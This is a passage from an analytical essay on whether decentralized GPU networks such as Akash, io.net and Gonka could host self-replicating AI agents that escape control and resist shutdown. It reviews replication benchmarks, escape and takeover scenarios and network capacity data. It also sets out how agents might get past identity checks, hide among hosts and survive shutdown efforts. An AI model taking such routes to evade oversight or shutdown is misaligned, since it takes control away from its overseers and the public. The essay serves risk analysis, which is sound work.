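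The first half of the Rogue Replication Timeline, a scenario in which AI agents copy themselves and rent computing power from cloud providers, never mentions decentralized networks. In mid-2026, someone publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with some cryptocurrency and instructions to copy itself. By November about 100,000 copies are running, 70% of them mainly to make money, and by early 2027 there are about a million. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centers, so they monitor computing power and make cloud companies check their customers' identities thoroughly. Many agents get past the checks by hacking or by finding people to help them. Such checks would seem to make a network without them more attractive. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares several such scenarios, likewise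 describes AIs replicating "over the cloud".

The best measurements of self-replication come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, divides the process into stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying onto it, and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Early models had trouble with such checks, which weakens the skeptics' argument because a decentralized network may not require them.

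The obstacle has probably shrunk since. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at copying themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI stresses that the tasks are simplified and thinks the models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The report's discussion of self-replication does not mention decentralized networks.

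Those scores are now well over a year old, and AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no newer ones. Other groups have since gone further. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a demonstration of both abilities, but notes that AISI had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent spread through an isolated test network using a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Both results make hacked computers look like a more serious alternative to rented ones.

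The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of the evidence, attributes the difficulty more to the models than to the hardware that runs them. The overview of its risk management chapter raises the concern that people can copy and modify open-weight models and run them outside controlled environments, where misuse is harder to prevent and trace. The overview does not mention decentralized networks.

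Other analysts worry most about the developer's own hardware. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The report's executive summary does not mention decentralized networks. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) says an AI would attack an AI company because "That's where the compute is." The Hugging Face break-in, which agents carried out from OpenAI's own infrastructure, fits this pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies it as unauthorized resource acquisition.

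This fairly consistent picture supports the skeptics. But an analyst who doesn't mention decentralized networks hasn't necessarily considered and dismissed them. AISI needed a way for its test models to buy computing power, and a cloud provider was the obvious choice.

These analyses also deal mainly with where an agent would first get computing power, but the ability to shut it down depends on whether it can keep that access. A developer that discovers a rogue agent in its data center will want to remove it, as will the owner of a hacked computer. An ordinary cloud company can close all of a customer's machines at once. A host on a decentralized network, by contrast, has accepted the job, earns rent from it and may never learn what it is. Of the alternatives, only the hardware of a willing helper looks clearly as good for an agent trying to keep running. AISI found that models were weakest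 at keeping access to machines they had obtained, so decentralized networks could matter if they made this easier, even if no agent needed them to get started.

Finally, the argument assumes that an agent escapes and then looks for somewhere to run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents. Those people choose the infrastructure, and the lower price of a hacked computer matters little to builders like the ones Hu and colleagues interviewed.

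### Is paying for computing power easy to block?

Part of the argument about alternatives depends on whether governments could stop rogue agents from buying computing power at all. People who study AI risk have argued about this on their forums since 2024, when the post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* called for a nonproliferation treaty. The post describes open-source AI as a severe threat and warns of a point of no return, after which agents that can copy and adapt themselves would be very hard to stop.

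In the debate that followed, one skeptic argued that an agent might get money through crime, which is hard to prevent, but that it would be relatively easy to stop the agent from paying for computing power. The skeptic added that the more copies an agent had working for it, the easier it would be to detect and shut down.

Two people disagreed. One replied that blocking such purchases would mean controlling who can buy or rent industry-standard eight-processor servers, which seemed quite difficult. The other pointed to the many data center and gaming processors that nobody tracks, and to people who could acquire them for an agent. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated this hardware, other countries might keep looser rules. Another participant said they had rented three eight-processor servers the week before without any identity check.

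The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The person who pointed to untracked processors also thought that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the supply, and said they were not claiming that the agents could get even 5% of it. They argued only that shutting the agents down completely might be hard, even with a concerted effort. The skeptic was mostly interested in how much harm such agents could do, which depends on how many there are. The replies seem stronger on the narrower question of whether anyone can stop every copy, because a control that blocks 95% of purchases still leaves some agents running.

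Neither reply relied on decentralized networks. If ordinary suppliers already rent out powerful servers without asking who the customer is, decentralized networks add little today, as the skeptics say. But if governments made those suppliers check, as the skeptic thought feasible, the networks could become the main gap in the controls. Unlike a cloud company, a host on a decentralized network may have no office, no license to lose and no staff to read a new rule, and it may accept customers automatically. Some sellers of model output are just as open. Hu and Long note that Venice.ai takes cryptocurrency and asks for no account.

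### A defense of models that nobody can switch off

Alexander Long of Pluralis Research accepts that decentralization can produce an AI that nobody can switch off, but argues that decentralization still makes AI safer overall. Unlike most skeptics, who play down the shutdown problem, he calls it the core risk of the approach and weighs it against other dangers.

Decentralized networks could train models as well as host them. In what Long calls protocol learning, many people lend their computers to train one large model and receive shares of its ownership in return. Each computer holds only part of the model, with some duplication, and the owners run it together and can sell access. The shares are worth something only if nobody can take the whole model and run it more cheaply elsewhere, so Long's design requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing power than training the model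 from scratch. In 2024 no system met all the requirements at the scale of a leading model, though Long considered the remaining obstacles to be engineering problems.

A few people at a company that owns a model can order the power cut to its data centers. Under protocol learning, the model keeps running after some participants leave, as long as the remaining computers can hold all its parts. To stop it, participants would have to withdraw at about the same time and give up their income from it, and newcomers would have to not take their places. A model that was good at influencing people could recruit more participants. Long calls this the "No-Off" problem.

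Long sees one way to stop a dangerous model in an emergency, and it depends on how the network checks its participants' work. If the network checks only a sample and confiscates the deposit of anyone it catches cheating, many outsiders could join and ruin a training run by deliberately contributing bad updates. They would lose a lot of money, but they might stop the model. If the network could verify all the work with little computation, this would fail, and the only option left might be to disrupt the physical communication lines. Long doesn't dwell on the fact that bad training updates also do nothing to a model that has finished training and is already in use.

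Long weighs several benefits against this danger. Ownership would be spread among many people and countries instead of a handful of companies. Pooled resources would weaken the incentive to race, since no company could match them. The training data and methods would be public, so nobody could secretly plant harmful behavior. And because nobody could extract the weights, no individual could remove a model's safeguards, as people can with open-weight models.

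The last of these is the most relevant to shutdown, and it supports Long's argument more than the paper makes explicit. A model that nobody can extract leaves no copies from which to restart an agent, whereas an open-weight model does. If enough participants left, the model would be gone. Many people would have to cooperate to shut it down, but the shutdown might last.

The other benefits are less certain. Public training data makes it harder to hide a deliberate flaw, but Long claims that it removes the whole category of risk, including dangerous behavior that emerges by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contradicts this, stating that developers cannot always predict what behavior will emerge from training and that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. These developers already have full access to their training data, so making it public would not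 solve the problem.

Long's account of racing has a similar weakness, because it works only if the shared network becomes so dominant that rivals give up. Until then, the network would be one more competitor. Long also expects contributors to favor whichever models promise the highest returns, which sounds like a race between models instead of companies.

The claim that pooled resources would far exceed any company's rests on a comparison with Bitcoin. In 2022 the computers that maintain Bitcoin drew about 17 gigawatts on average, roughly 70 times what Meta's planned processors would use at full power. Bitcoin shows that payment can bring together an enormous amount of hardware under shared rules. But Bitcoin mining machines do one kind of calculation and can't run an AI model. An AI network would need graphics processors, and it would have to compete with AI companies for them.

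Long concludes that overall risk falls, but gives no estimate of how likely a dangerous model is or how much worse it would be if nobody could stop it. Even if every benefit were real, the conclusion would not follow without some way of comparing the benefits with the harm. Concentrated corporate power is a serious problem, but laws and elections can sometimes correct it later, whereas there might be no later chance to correct the harm done by a capable hostile AI that nobody can switch off. Long's affiliation also matters, because the paper promises technical details of such a network in later work.

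Little of this defense applies to the agents that now run on decentralized networks. An agent that rents a server on Akash and runs an open-weight model has no community of owners overseeing it, and anyone can copy or modify its weights, so it has none of the protection Long's design is supposed to provide.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree that every machine has an owner, that an escaped agent could start on an ordinary cloud, and that enough people acting together could stop it. They disagree about how much cooperation that would take and how quickly it would come. Hu and Rong expect some host to keep accepting the agent after others refuse. A skeptic who thinks these networks are decentralized in name only expects a few companies to decide for most hosts whether to run the agent.

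The two sides also mean different things by a small network. Skeptics mean one with a small share of the world's computing power, but such a network may still have suitable machines free when an agent needs one.

Hu and Rong disagree with the skeptics about whether anyone can tell an owner which machine to switch off when an agent runs on sealed hardware. Hu and Rong's argument holds only if the agent stays hidden or keeps moving, while one reliable way to trace it would be enough for the skeptics' argument.

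People disagree about how much money matters because they expect different kinds of agents. An agent that steals computing power doesn't need to pay for it, so a marketplace offers it little until the owners of the stolen machines start removing it. An agent that pays can stay with a willing host, as long as it earns enough and nobody freezes its funds.

The two sides also have different agents in mind. The threat analyses are mostly about a model that escapes and takes whatever computers it can get. Hu and Rong mostly write about people who build an agent to be beyond anyone's control and choose infrastructure for that purpose. Decentralized networks could be essential to those builders even if they are nearly irrelevant to an escaped model.

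The hardest disagreement to settle with evidence is over what to compare the networks with. They may add little risk compared with today's cloud companies, some of which rent to strangers with few questions. Hu and Rong's worry makes more sense if governments eventually require those companies to check every large customer. How much the networks matter would then depend on whether the same rules can be applied to their hosts.

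## How much computing power the networks really have

An agent that loses its machine has to find another, so the argument that agents could be unstoppable depends partly on how many machines these networks can offer. Published counts range from a few hundred graphics processors (GPUs) to several hundred thousand. Much of the difference comes from people counting different things under the same name.

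### Claimed, verified, on offer and in use

The main figure a network advertises is usually the number of GPUs it claims owners have connected, sometimes over a long period. Some networks also test whether a GPU exists and is the model its owner says it is. An agent looking for a new host can use only GPUs that no customer is renting and whose hosts are online and accepting customers. Networks rarely advertise how many of these they have.

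The number of GPUs connected to a network can be far larger than the number customers can use. io.net is a network that pools GPUs from data centers, crypto miners and individuals. Cryptonary's *AI DePIN new project solving a trillion dollar computing crisis*, an undated article written around a change of leadership at io.net, gives figures from the company's public dashboard. Owners had connected 817,992 GPUs in the previous 30 days. Of these, 117,343 had passed a test that io.net repeats every six hours, and customers could deploy work on 19,578, or about one in 42 of those connected.

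An earlier report by Cryptonary had put the last figure at 30,885. Cryptonary inferred that the team had originally published wrong numbers, but hosts leaving the network would also explain the drop.

### Where Akash's thousand GPUs went

Akash is easier to follow over time because its budget proposals are public. Javed's *2025 Year in Review* reports that the network had over 1,000 GPUs and that customers used 60% of them on average.

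The figures for early 2026 are far lower. They come from a 15 May 2026 report by the research firm Messari, as described in TokenPost's machine-written summary, *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. In the first quarter, Akash had an average of 58 active hosts with 334 GPUs on offer, of which customers were using 84. An average of 583 leases were active at a time. Leases brought in $253,250 over the quarter, down from $460,510 the quarter before.

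TokenPost reports GPU utilization of 33.7%, but 84 busy GPUs out of 334 is 25%. The error may have come from dividing the 84 busy GPUs by the 250 idle ones, which gives 33.6%.

The number of GPUs offered on Akash fell by 57.5% in a single quarter, which implies that about 786 remained at the end of 2025. The main reason seems to be that Akash had been paying the owners of many of these GPUs to offer them. Since February 2024, holders of Akash's token had voted to fund programs in which Overclock Labs, the company that develops the network, would sign contracts with owners of high-end GPUs. Akash Network's *Prop 273* lists 328 GPUs under the first program, at a cost of about $5.1 million. Akash Network's *Prop 303*, from September 2025, lists 808 under the second, for another $10.3 million. Most of the contracts lasted about a year.

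By January 2026 several contracts were about to expire. In Akash Network's *Prop 315*, Overclock Labs warned that the network would lose the GPUs without more money, and asked for enough to keep 120 of them. It had previously wanted to spend part of that money on 32 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, but these were expensive and hard to get.

In the same proposal, Overclock Labs writes that its programs had brought in "over 1,100" GPUs, which helps explain the claim of over 1,000. The two lists add up to 1,136. But the first program's 12-month contracts dated from 2024, so many had probably ended before the last of the second program's GPUs arrived. Akash may therefore never have had 1,100 subsidized GPUs at the same time.

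The 60% figure seems to cover only the subsidized GPU models. Between December 2024 and November 2025, customers used 59% of the H100s, Nvidia's standard data-center GPU of recent years, and between 56% and 62% of the other three models in the program. Messari's figures imply that customers were using only about 197 of the whole network's 786 GPUs, or 25%, in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the most heavily used GPUs may have left by then, and GPUs outside the program may have been idle more often, but these possibilities don't easily explain the gap.

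Commitments under the second subsidy program alone came to more than three times the $3.15 million that customers spent on the whole network in 2025, although Overclock Labs returned some of the GPUs' earnings to the common fund. An agent that relied on Akash for spare GPUs would therefore have depended on a subsidy that token holders could let lapse.

Since then, the network has shrunk, but customers have used a larger share of it. Use of the subsidized GPUs rose from 59% in February 2026 to 72% in May, while daily revenue rose from $2,297 to $4,950, according to Akash Network's *Prop 329* (2026). AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* (2026) reports 217 available GPUs in May. On 23 June, the network had 61 hosts and 249 GPUs, 119 of which were in use, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an investor's analysis that quotes Akash's own data.

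A copy of the dashboard that Akash Network published in late 2024 showed 427 of 645 GPUs in use. Akash was much busier before the 2026 decline than after it. The number of idle GPUs, which matters most to an agent that has just lost its host, was 218 in late 2024, about 250 in early 2026 and 130 in June.

Even an idle GPU may not be available to rent. When Jordan Nanos, Daniel Nishball and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed Akash Network, they couldn't rent an H100 or its successor, the H200. They then requested an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid from a provider. This was a single attempt by one team, but bids on Akash are supposed to arrive within minutes.

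### Most of Akash's customers don't rent GPUs

Akash had 583 leases but only 84 GPUs in use, so at least 499 leases, or 86%, must have used no GPU. The average lease brought in about 20 cents an hour. Most of Akash's customers were evidently renting ordinary processors, which are enough to run an agent's controlling software if its model runs elsewhere.

Ordinary processors were much easier to find than GPUs. Akash had 11,690 virtual processors (shares of an ordinary processor that a customer can rent) in the first quarter, and customers were using 2,420. If each agent's software needed two, the idle ones could have run over 4,600 agents, with about 13 gigabytes of memory each. Such agents could run on the network even during a GPU shortage, but they would still depend on whoever supplied their models.

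There is little sign that agents already rent machines on this scale. Javed reports that customers created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, up 466%, while the number active at the end of the year fell by 69%. She reads this as a shift to short AI jobs that fits Akash's expectation that agents will rent computing power for one task and then release it. But a deployment runs nothing until it leads to a lease. New leases rose by only 2.2%, to 126,025, so at most about 4% of the deployments could have led to one. Javed also mentions a spam attack on the network in March 2025, which may account for some of the deployments without leases.

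Leases on Akash are usually short. Customers opened 43,540 in the first quarter of 2026, and 583 were active at a time, so the average lease lasted just over a day. Trial accounts probably explain part of this, because Akash closes their deployments after 24 hours. An agent that stayed on one host for months would be unusual but not necessarily suspicious, since websites and blockchain servers also run for months.

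### The larger claims

io.net claims far more hardware than Akash. *io.net vs Aethir*, a comparison that io.net published in April 2026, puts the network at over 320,000 GPUs in more than 130 countries and states that its tests ensure every one is real and active.

The GPU total for io.net is open to doubt because attackers registered fake devices on the network in 2024. Own Your Mind, a website that scores crypto projects on decentralization, gives a similar total of 327,000 verified GPUs but notes that io.net's own servers control the verification. The dashboard that Cryptonary quoted showed only about a third as many verified GPUs.

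Owners have an incentive to fake hardware when a network rewards them for connecting GPUs, whether or not customers rent the GPUs. A dishonest owner can make one cheap card report itself as many expensive ones. Akash pays hosts mainly through rent, which makes faking less profitable, but it has not solved the problem. In an engineering proposal, Akash Network (2026) acknowledges that customers cannot reliably tell from the blockchain whether a host is authentic, and plans a verification scheme.

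Fake GPUs make it harder to estimate how many hosts an agent could move to, but an agent can't run on them. They may even hinder an agent, because it might waste time and money on hosts that don't have the hardware they advertise.

Aethir, which serves cloud gaming as well as AI, claims over 435,000 "containers", which are software-defined units of computing power. Several containers may share one GPU, so the number can't be compared with a count of GPUs, as io.net, a competitor with an interest in making this point, notes. io.net says Aethir has about 3,000 H100s. Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *Aethir* that the network "has not taken off yet for AI" and that customers have to fill out a form to buy time on it.

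Aethir also claims annual revenue of over $147 million, based on the third quarter of 2025. But according to a summary on Binance of a report by Messari and the investment firm Escape Velocity, all decentralized infrastructure projects together, including wireless and mapping networks, had $72 million in revenue recorded on blockchains in 2025. Both figures could be true if most of Aethir's customers pay outside the blockchain. Those customers would probably be businesses with ordinary contracts rather than anonymous agents with crypto wallets.

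Gonka, which sells only model output, claimed over 12,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 card, so a weaker card counts as a fraction. Yet Gonka's customers reportedly used only about 100 million tokens a day (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word).

At the rate Akash's GPUs process tokens, five GPUs could have handled all of Gonka's traffic. Akash's inference service, AkashML, was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day in early 2026, according to Javed, when customers were using an average of 84 GPUs across the whole network. That is at least 20 million tokens per GPU per day, if GPU use that day was close to the quarterly average. Gonka's models may need more computing power per token, but even if they needed a hundred times as much, more than 11,000 of its 12,000 GPUs would have had no customers to serve.

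Hosts may have connected their hardware partly because Gonka's voting rules reward owners who join before there is much demand. This would give an agent a lot of spare computing power for running models, as long as the hosts stay.

The table brings these counts together. A dash means that no figure was given.

| Network | Date | Claimed | Verified | On offer | In use | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
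| Akash | 2025 | over 1,000 GPUs | – | – | 60% | Akash, in Javed |
| Akash | January–March 2026 | – | – | 334 | 84 | Messari, in TokenPost |
| Akash | 23 June 2026 | – | – | 249 | 119 | Akash, in indiebuidl |
| io.net | undated | 817,992 GPUs | 117,343 | 19,578 | – | io.net, in Cryptonary |
| io.net | April 2026 | over 320,000 GPUs | all, by its own account | – | – | io.net, in *io.net vs Aethir* |
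| Aethir | April 2026 | over 435,000 containers, about 3,000 H100s | – | – | – | Aethir, in *io.net vs Aethir* |
| Gonka | December 2025 | over 12,000 H100-equivalents | – | – | about 100 million tokens a day | Gonka |

### A tiny share of the world's supply

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power in December 2025. Even if each of Akash's 334 GPUs had been as powerful as an H100, they would have made up about 0.002% of that total. Gonka's claimed 12,000 would have made up about 0.08%. The world's total has grown since then, so the same hardware would be a smaller share today.

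A single data center can have far more GPUs than most of these networks. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, which was originally built for Elon Musk's AI company, and 42,000 at one cluster of the cloud company CoreWeave. One part of Jean Zay, a public academic supercomputer in France, has 416 A100s, an older Nvidia model. That is more GPUs than all of Akash had in early 2026.

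The skeptics are right that the networks are small, at least those whose hardware outsiders can count, but their small size would do little to keep a few agents from running on them. If each agent used a million tokens a day, one GPU could serve 20 of them at AkashML's rate, and the 130 GPUs idle on Akash in June could have served 2,600. This is a rough upper limit, because many of those GPUs may lack the memory for a capable model and others may not have been rentable.

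On the same assumptions, the 100,000 copies in the Rogue Replication Timeline would need about 5,000 GPUs, 20 times as many as Akash had in June. Gonka could supply their output of a hundred billion tokens a day if its claimed capacity is real. But that would be a thousand times its reported traffic, so its hosts would almost certainly notice.

If agents that needed GPUs multiplied on a network like Akash, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, their number would level off in the low thousands at most. That is still more than enough room for one agent to hide from anyone trying to shut down all its copies.

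### Who has the machines

A network is easier to close off when there are fewer people to persuade. Akash has around 60 hosts, few enough for one person to contact in a week. Messari notes that they have mostly been data-center operators. Overclock Labs sought bids from data centers from the beginning, when Akash Network (2024) set up its first subsidy.

The GPUs are more concentrated than the number of hosts suggests. In January 2026, Overclock Labs had 152 GPUs under contract, including the 120 whose contracts it renewed and 32 others. If all 152 were online, they made up 46% of the GPUs on offer in the first quarter and 61% in June.

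The company's share of the GPUs that customers rent is probably even higher. In February, customers used 59% of the renewed GPUs, or about 71 GPUs if all 120 were running. Across the whole network, an average of 84 GPUs were in use that quarter. Overclock Labs may not own the renewed machines, but it signs the contracts and collects the rent, most of which it passes on to the common fund, so anyone who wanted an agent removed from them would know which company to contact.

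Control of ordinary processors is probably more spread out, because nearly any host can supply them. An agent that runs only its controlling software on Akash would therefore have more hosts to choose from than one that also needs a GPU.

Some hosts may not own any hardware. New hosts can set up Akash's software on virtual machines rented from a cloud company, and Javed writes that anyone who can rent such a machine can become a host. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis also reports hearing of AI hardware customers who divide up the clusters they rent and sublet the parts.

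When an Akash host rents its machines from a cloud company, that company can stop every agent on them by closing the host's account, even if the host refuses to act. But this control point is harder to find. An investigator who traces an agent to an address at a large cloud company may be looking at a host's account, which also contains the work of several unrelated customers. Closing the account would stop their work too. No published count shows what share of Akash's hosts rent their machines this way.

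io.net's hardware is much more scattered, but its control is not. According to Own Your Mind, io.net's servers also schedule jobs and deploy clusters, so the site considers it a centralized marketplace with decentralized hardware. By that account, io.net belongs with Vast.ai and Salad for the purposes of a shutdown. Aethir's order form likewise suggests that someone at a company sees who the customer is.

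The two networks that claim the most hardware thus both seem to have a company between customers and the machines. Akash has less central control by design, but one company holds the contracts for much of its small stock of GPUs. Gonka claims thousands of GPUs and has no company that can turn a customer away, which makes it the important exception if its numbers are right. Its largest hosts could still have a great deal of influence.

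### How fast capacity could grow

All these counts could soon be too high or too low. Akash gained GPUs over about a year and a half by paying for them, then lost more than half in three months.

Doing that again with a thousand H100s would cost about $13 million for a year, at the $1.50 an hour per GPU that Overclock Labs budgeted in January 2026. A company, a government or one rich enthusiast could afford it. Dean Ball's acquaintances who want to release self-sustaining agents would not need to put the GPUs on a network, though they might prefer to if they wanted the agents to keep running after their own deaths.

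Finding the GPUs would be harder. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the companies it asked were sold out. By September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) was reporting that "GPU supply has gone to zero". An owner who can get $2.35 elsewhere has little reason to accept $1.50 on Akash, so the shortage may have contributed to the network's decline.

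When GPUs are scarce, an agent with little money may be more tempted to steal computing power than to rent it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that the next agents to escape successfully would try to take over a neocloud, one of the newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to run more copies. He urged these companies to improve their security. A single neocloud may have many times more GPUs than Akash.

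Akash hopes to avoid the shortage through Homenode, which adds hardware that data centers don't compete for. Early access began in February 2026. Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* invites owners of home machines, small groups of machines in shared facilities, and former mining hardware, presumably graphics cards rather than Bitcoin's specialized machines.

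With Homenode, the hosts would be households rather than data-center operators, and there would be many more of them. Javed argues that this protects against attacks on data centers, because home machines in Seoul and Frankfurt will keep running if a data center in the Middle East is hit. It would also make an agent harder to remove. Ten thousand households in many countries would be much harder to reach than a few dozen data-center operators, which have staff, landlords and a reputation to protect. The households also might not understand a request to remove the agent.

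So far this is mostly a plan. Four months after early access began, Akash had 249 GPUs in total, lower than its first-quarter average, though that count may not include every Homenode machine. Lim's *Akash Network Founder Unveils Plan to Scale GPU Supply* describes an earlier, bigger plan by Akash's chief executive, Greg Osuri, to draw on 11,000 professional data centers and seven million smaller ones, but in June 2026 the network had 61 hosts.

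Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, shows that home computers can join a network very quickly. It reached its peak in early 2020, when people rushed to help with research on the new coronavirus. The cause was popular, the software was free, and the volunteers didn't need to be paid. A network known for hosting agents that nobody can stop would be less likely to attract volunteers in this way, although most of its hosts might never know they were running such agents.

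Bitcoin grew by paying people to run its machines. It took more than a decade to become so large, and it needed a coin that became very valuable. Miners also bought machines that had no other use, so they had to keep mining or write the machines off. GPU owners can move their hardware to whoever pays more, as has happened with Akash. A decentralized AI network could therefore grow quickly if its token rose sharply in price, then shrink just as quickly if the price fell or AI companies offered more for the GPUs.

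Akash is also considering a kind of growth that would make agents easier to stop. Overclock Labs has described its later subsidies as preparation for Starcluster, a program under which Akash would own hardware directly. If Starcluster became the main source of new GPUs, the network would grow while depending on fewer owners. Growth through Homenode would spread the GPUs among more owners, so the number of GPUs alone would not show whether agents had become harder to shut down.

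## Which models could run on them, and how well

A spare GPU helps an agent only if the agent's model fits in the GPU's memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read billions of weights for each one. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3,300 gigabytes a second, while a fast solid-state drive supplies about 7. A large model that overflows onto a drive still works, but it may need several seconds per token.

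### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bits used to store each one. One trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes. Developers often use 8 or 16 bits, and rounding to 4 saves memory but slightly reduces quality.

A server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a model of this size fits on one machine. Some of the remaining 140 gigabytes has to serve as working memory, which holds intermediate results for the text so far and grows with the text's length. An RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need at least 21 cards.

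Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is close to this example. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it at 1.1 trillion parameters, or 550 gigabytes at 4 bits, and ranks it as the most capable American open-weight model. The most capable one from any country, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and takes up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits. Holding it in memory takes at least 18 H100s or 59 gaming cards. In practice, the H100 option means three eight-H100 servers, because two have only 1,280 gigabytes.

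K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model runs only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model K3.1 Pro builds on has 896 experts per layer and selects 16 for each token, plus two that always run. This design greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts. Reading 104 billion parameters from a drive instead would take about seven seconds per token.

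Few decentralized networks have room for many copies of such a model. The 130 GPUs idle on Akash in June could have held at most seven copies, even if all had been H100s. Small models are much easier to place. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one gaming card, and almost any host with a GPU could run it.

### Splitting a model among strangers

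No ordinary home computer has 1,400 gigabytes of GPU memory, but a large group of home computers does. Petals showed that volunteers could pool their GPUs to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Several newer systems build on this idea, including Parallax, which the company Gradient presented in 2025.

Such a system first has to assign layers to hosts. If K3.1 Pro has 93 layers, like its predecessor, each takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 24-gigabyte card has room for only one, so if every host holds whole layers, the model needs about 93 cards instead of the 59 in the simple calculation. Some researchers have put a layer's experts on different machines, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That would waste less memory but require more messages between machines.

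*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Petals for assigning layers without an overall plan, which leaves fast cards waiting for slow ones. The Parallax system keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few hosts per copy as it can, because an extra hop between hosts usually adds more time than the extra card saves. It then gives hosts with faster cards a larger share of the layers.

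When a request arrives, Parallax picks a chain of hosts that covers every layer once and in order. For K3.1 Pro, each host would pass its result to the next as about 7,000 numbers per token, or 14 kilobytes. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sending one token's result would take about two milliseconds.

Long documents are a bigger problem. If an agent gives the model 100,000 tokens of files and web pages, 1.4 gigabytes of intermediate results must be sent at every hop, which takes over three minutes on a home connection. Each host keeps its own part of the working memory, so this delay occurs only once per document, as long as the chain stays intact.

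Hosts leave without warning, so Parallax has them publish their current speed and network delays in a shared table every second or two. When a host goes offline, its entries expire and new requests take another route. If no complete chain remains, the system reassigns the layers. Tong and colleagues report that planning the reassignment for 256 GPUs takes less than 10 milliseconds. But a new host needs 20 minutes to download one 15-gigabyte layer at 100 megabits a second. The system also has to rebuild the part of the working memory that the old host held.

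A long chain of hosts is fragile. If 93 hosts are each online 99% of the time, independently, all 93 are online at once only 39% of the time. With two hosts for every layer, the model is available 99% of the time, but it needs twice as many cards.

This fragility helps anyone who wants to stop the model. They can break every chain by removing 2 of the 186 hosts, as long as both hold the same layer. The effect may not last, since a system like Parallax would give the missing layer to another host. To keep the model down, they would have to remove enough hosts that the rest no longer had the memory for all 93 layers, or keep removing each host that took over the missing layer.

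### Hosts that cheat

The hosts in a chain have no particular reason to trust each other. One of them could save money by returning random numbers or running a cheaper model, and a single false result corrupts all the computation after it.

*SENTINEL* (2026) explains why a common defense against dishonest computers fails when a model is split across hosts. When many computers train full copies of a model, a network can combine their results so that one dishonest computer has little influence. In a split model, each host does a different part of the work, so their results can't be combined this way. *SENTINEL* instead checks the results that hosts send to each other, but its method is for training, not inference.

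For a model already in use, a network could send the same work to two hosts with the same layers and compare their answers. Doing this for every token would double the computation. Checking a random sample takes less, and it can deter cheating if hosts have deposits to lose, as they do on Gonka. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to tolerate small discrepancies.

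If checks on hosts' results are weak, authorities could interfere with an agent by joining as hosts and returning false results, instead of persuading hosts to leave. Long suggests a similar approach for stopping a training run. But unless the authorities could tell which requests came from the agent, they would also ruin the answers of every other customer whose requests they handled.

### Distance makes split models slow

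The main weakness of a split model is its speed. The model can't start on a new token until the previous one has passed through the last stage and returned to the first, where a stage is one host's share of the layers. The minimum time per token is therefore:

T = S × (d + c)

Here *S* is the number of stages, *d* is the network delay for one hop, and *c* is the average computing time per stage. With 21 stages and a delay of 30 milliseconds, the network delay alone is 0.63 seconds per token. A single stream of text then can't exceed about 1.6 tokens a second, even with infinitely fast processors. If every result has to go through the user's computer on its way to the next host, each stage takes two trips and that maximum speed halves.

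The table applies the same delay to K3.1 Pro, assuming that it has 93 layers and that each host holds whole layers. The speeds are upper limits because they exclude computing time.

| Model and hosts | Stages | Network delay per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 24 GB gaming cards | 21 | 0.63 s | 1.6 |
| K3.1 Pro, 24 GB gaming cards | 93 | 2.79 s | 0.36 |
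| K3.1 Pro, single H100s | 19 | 0.57 s | 1.8 |
| K3.1 Pro, eight-processor servers | 3 | 0.09 s | 11 |

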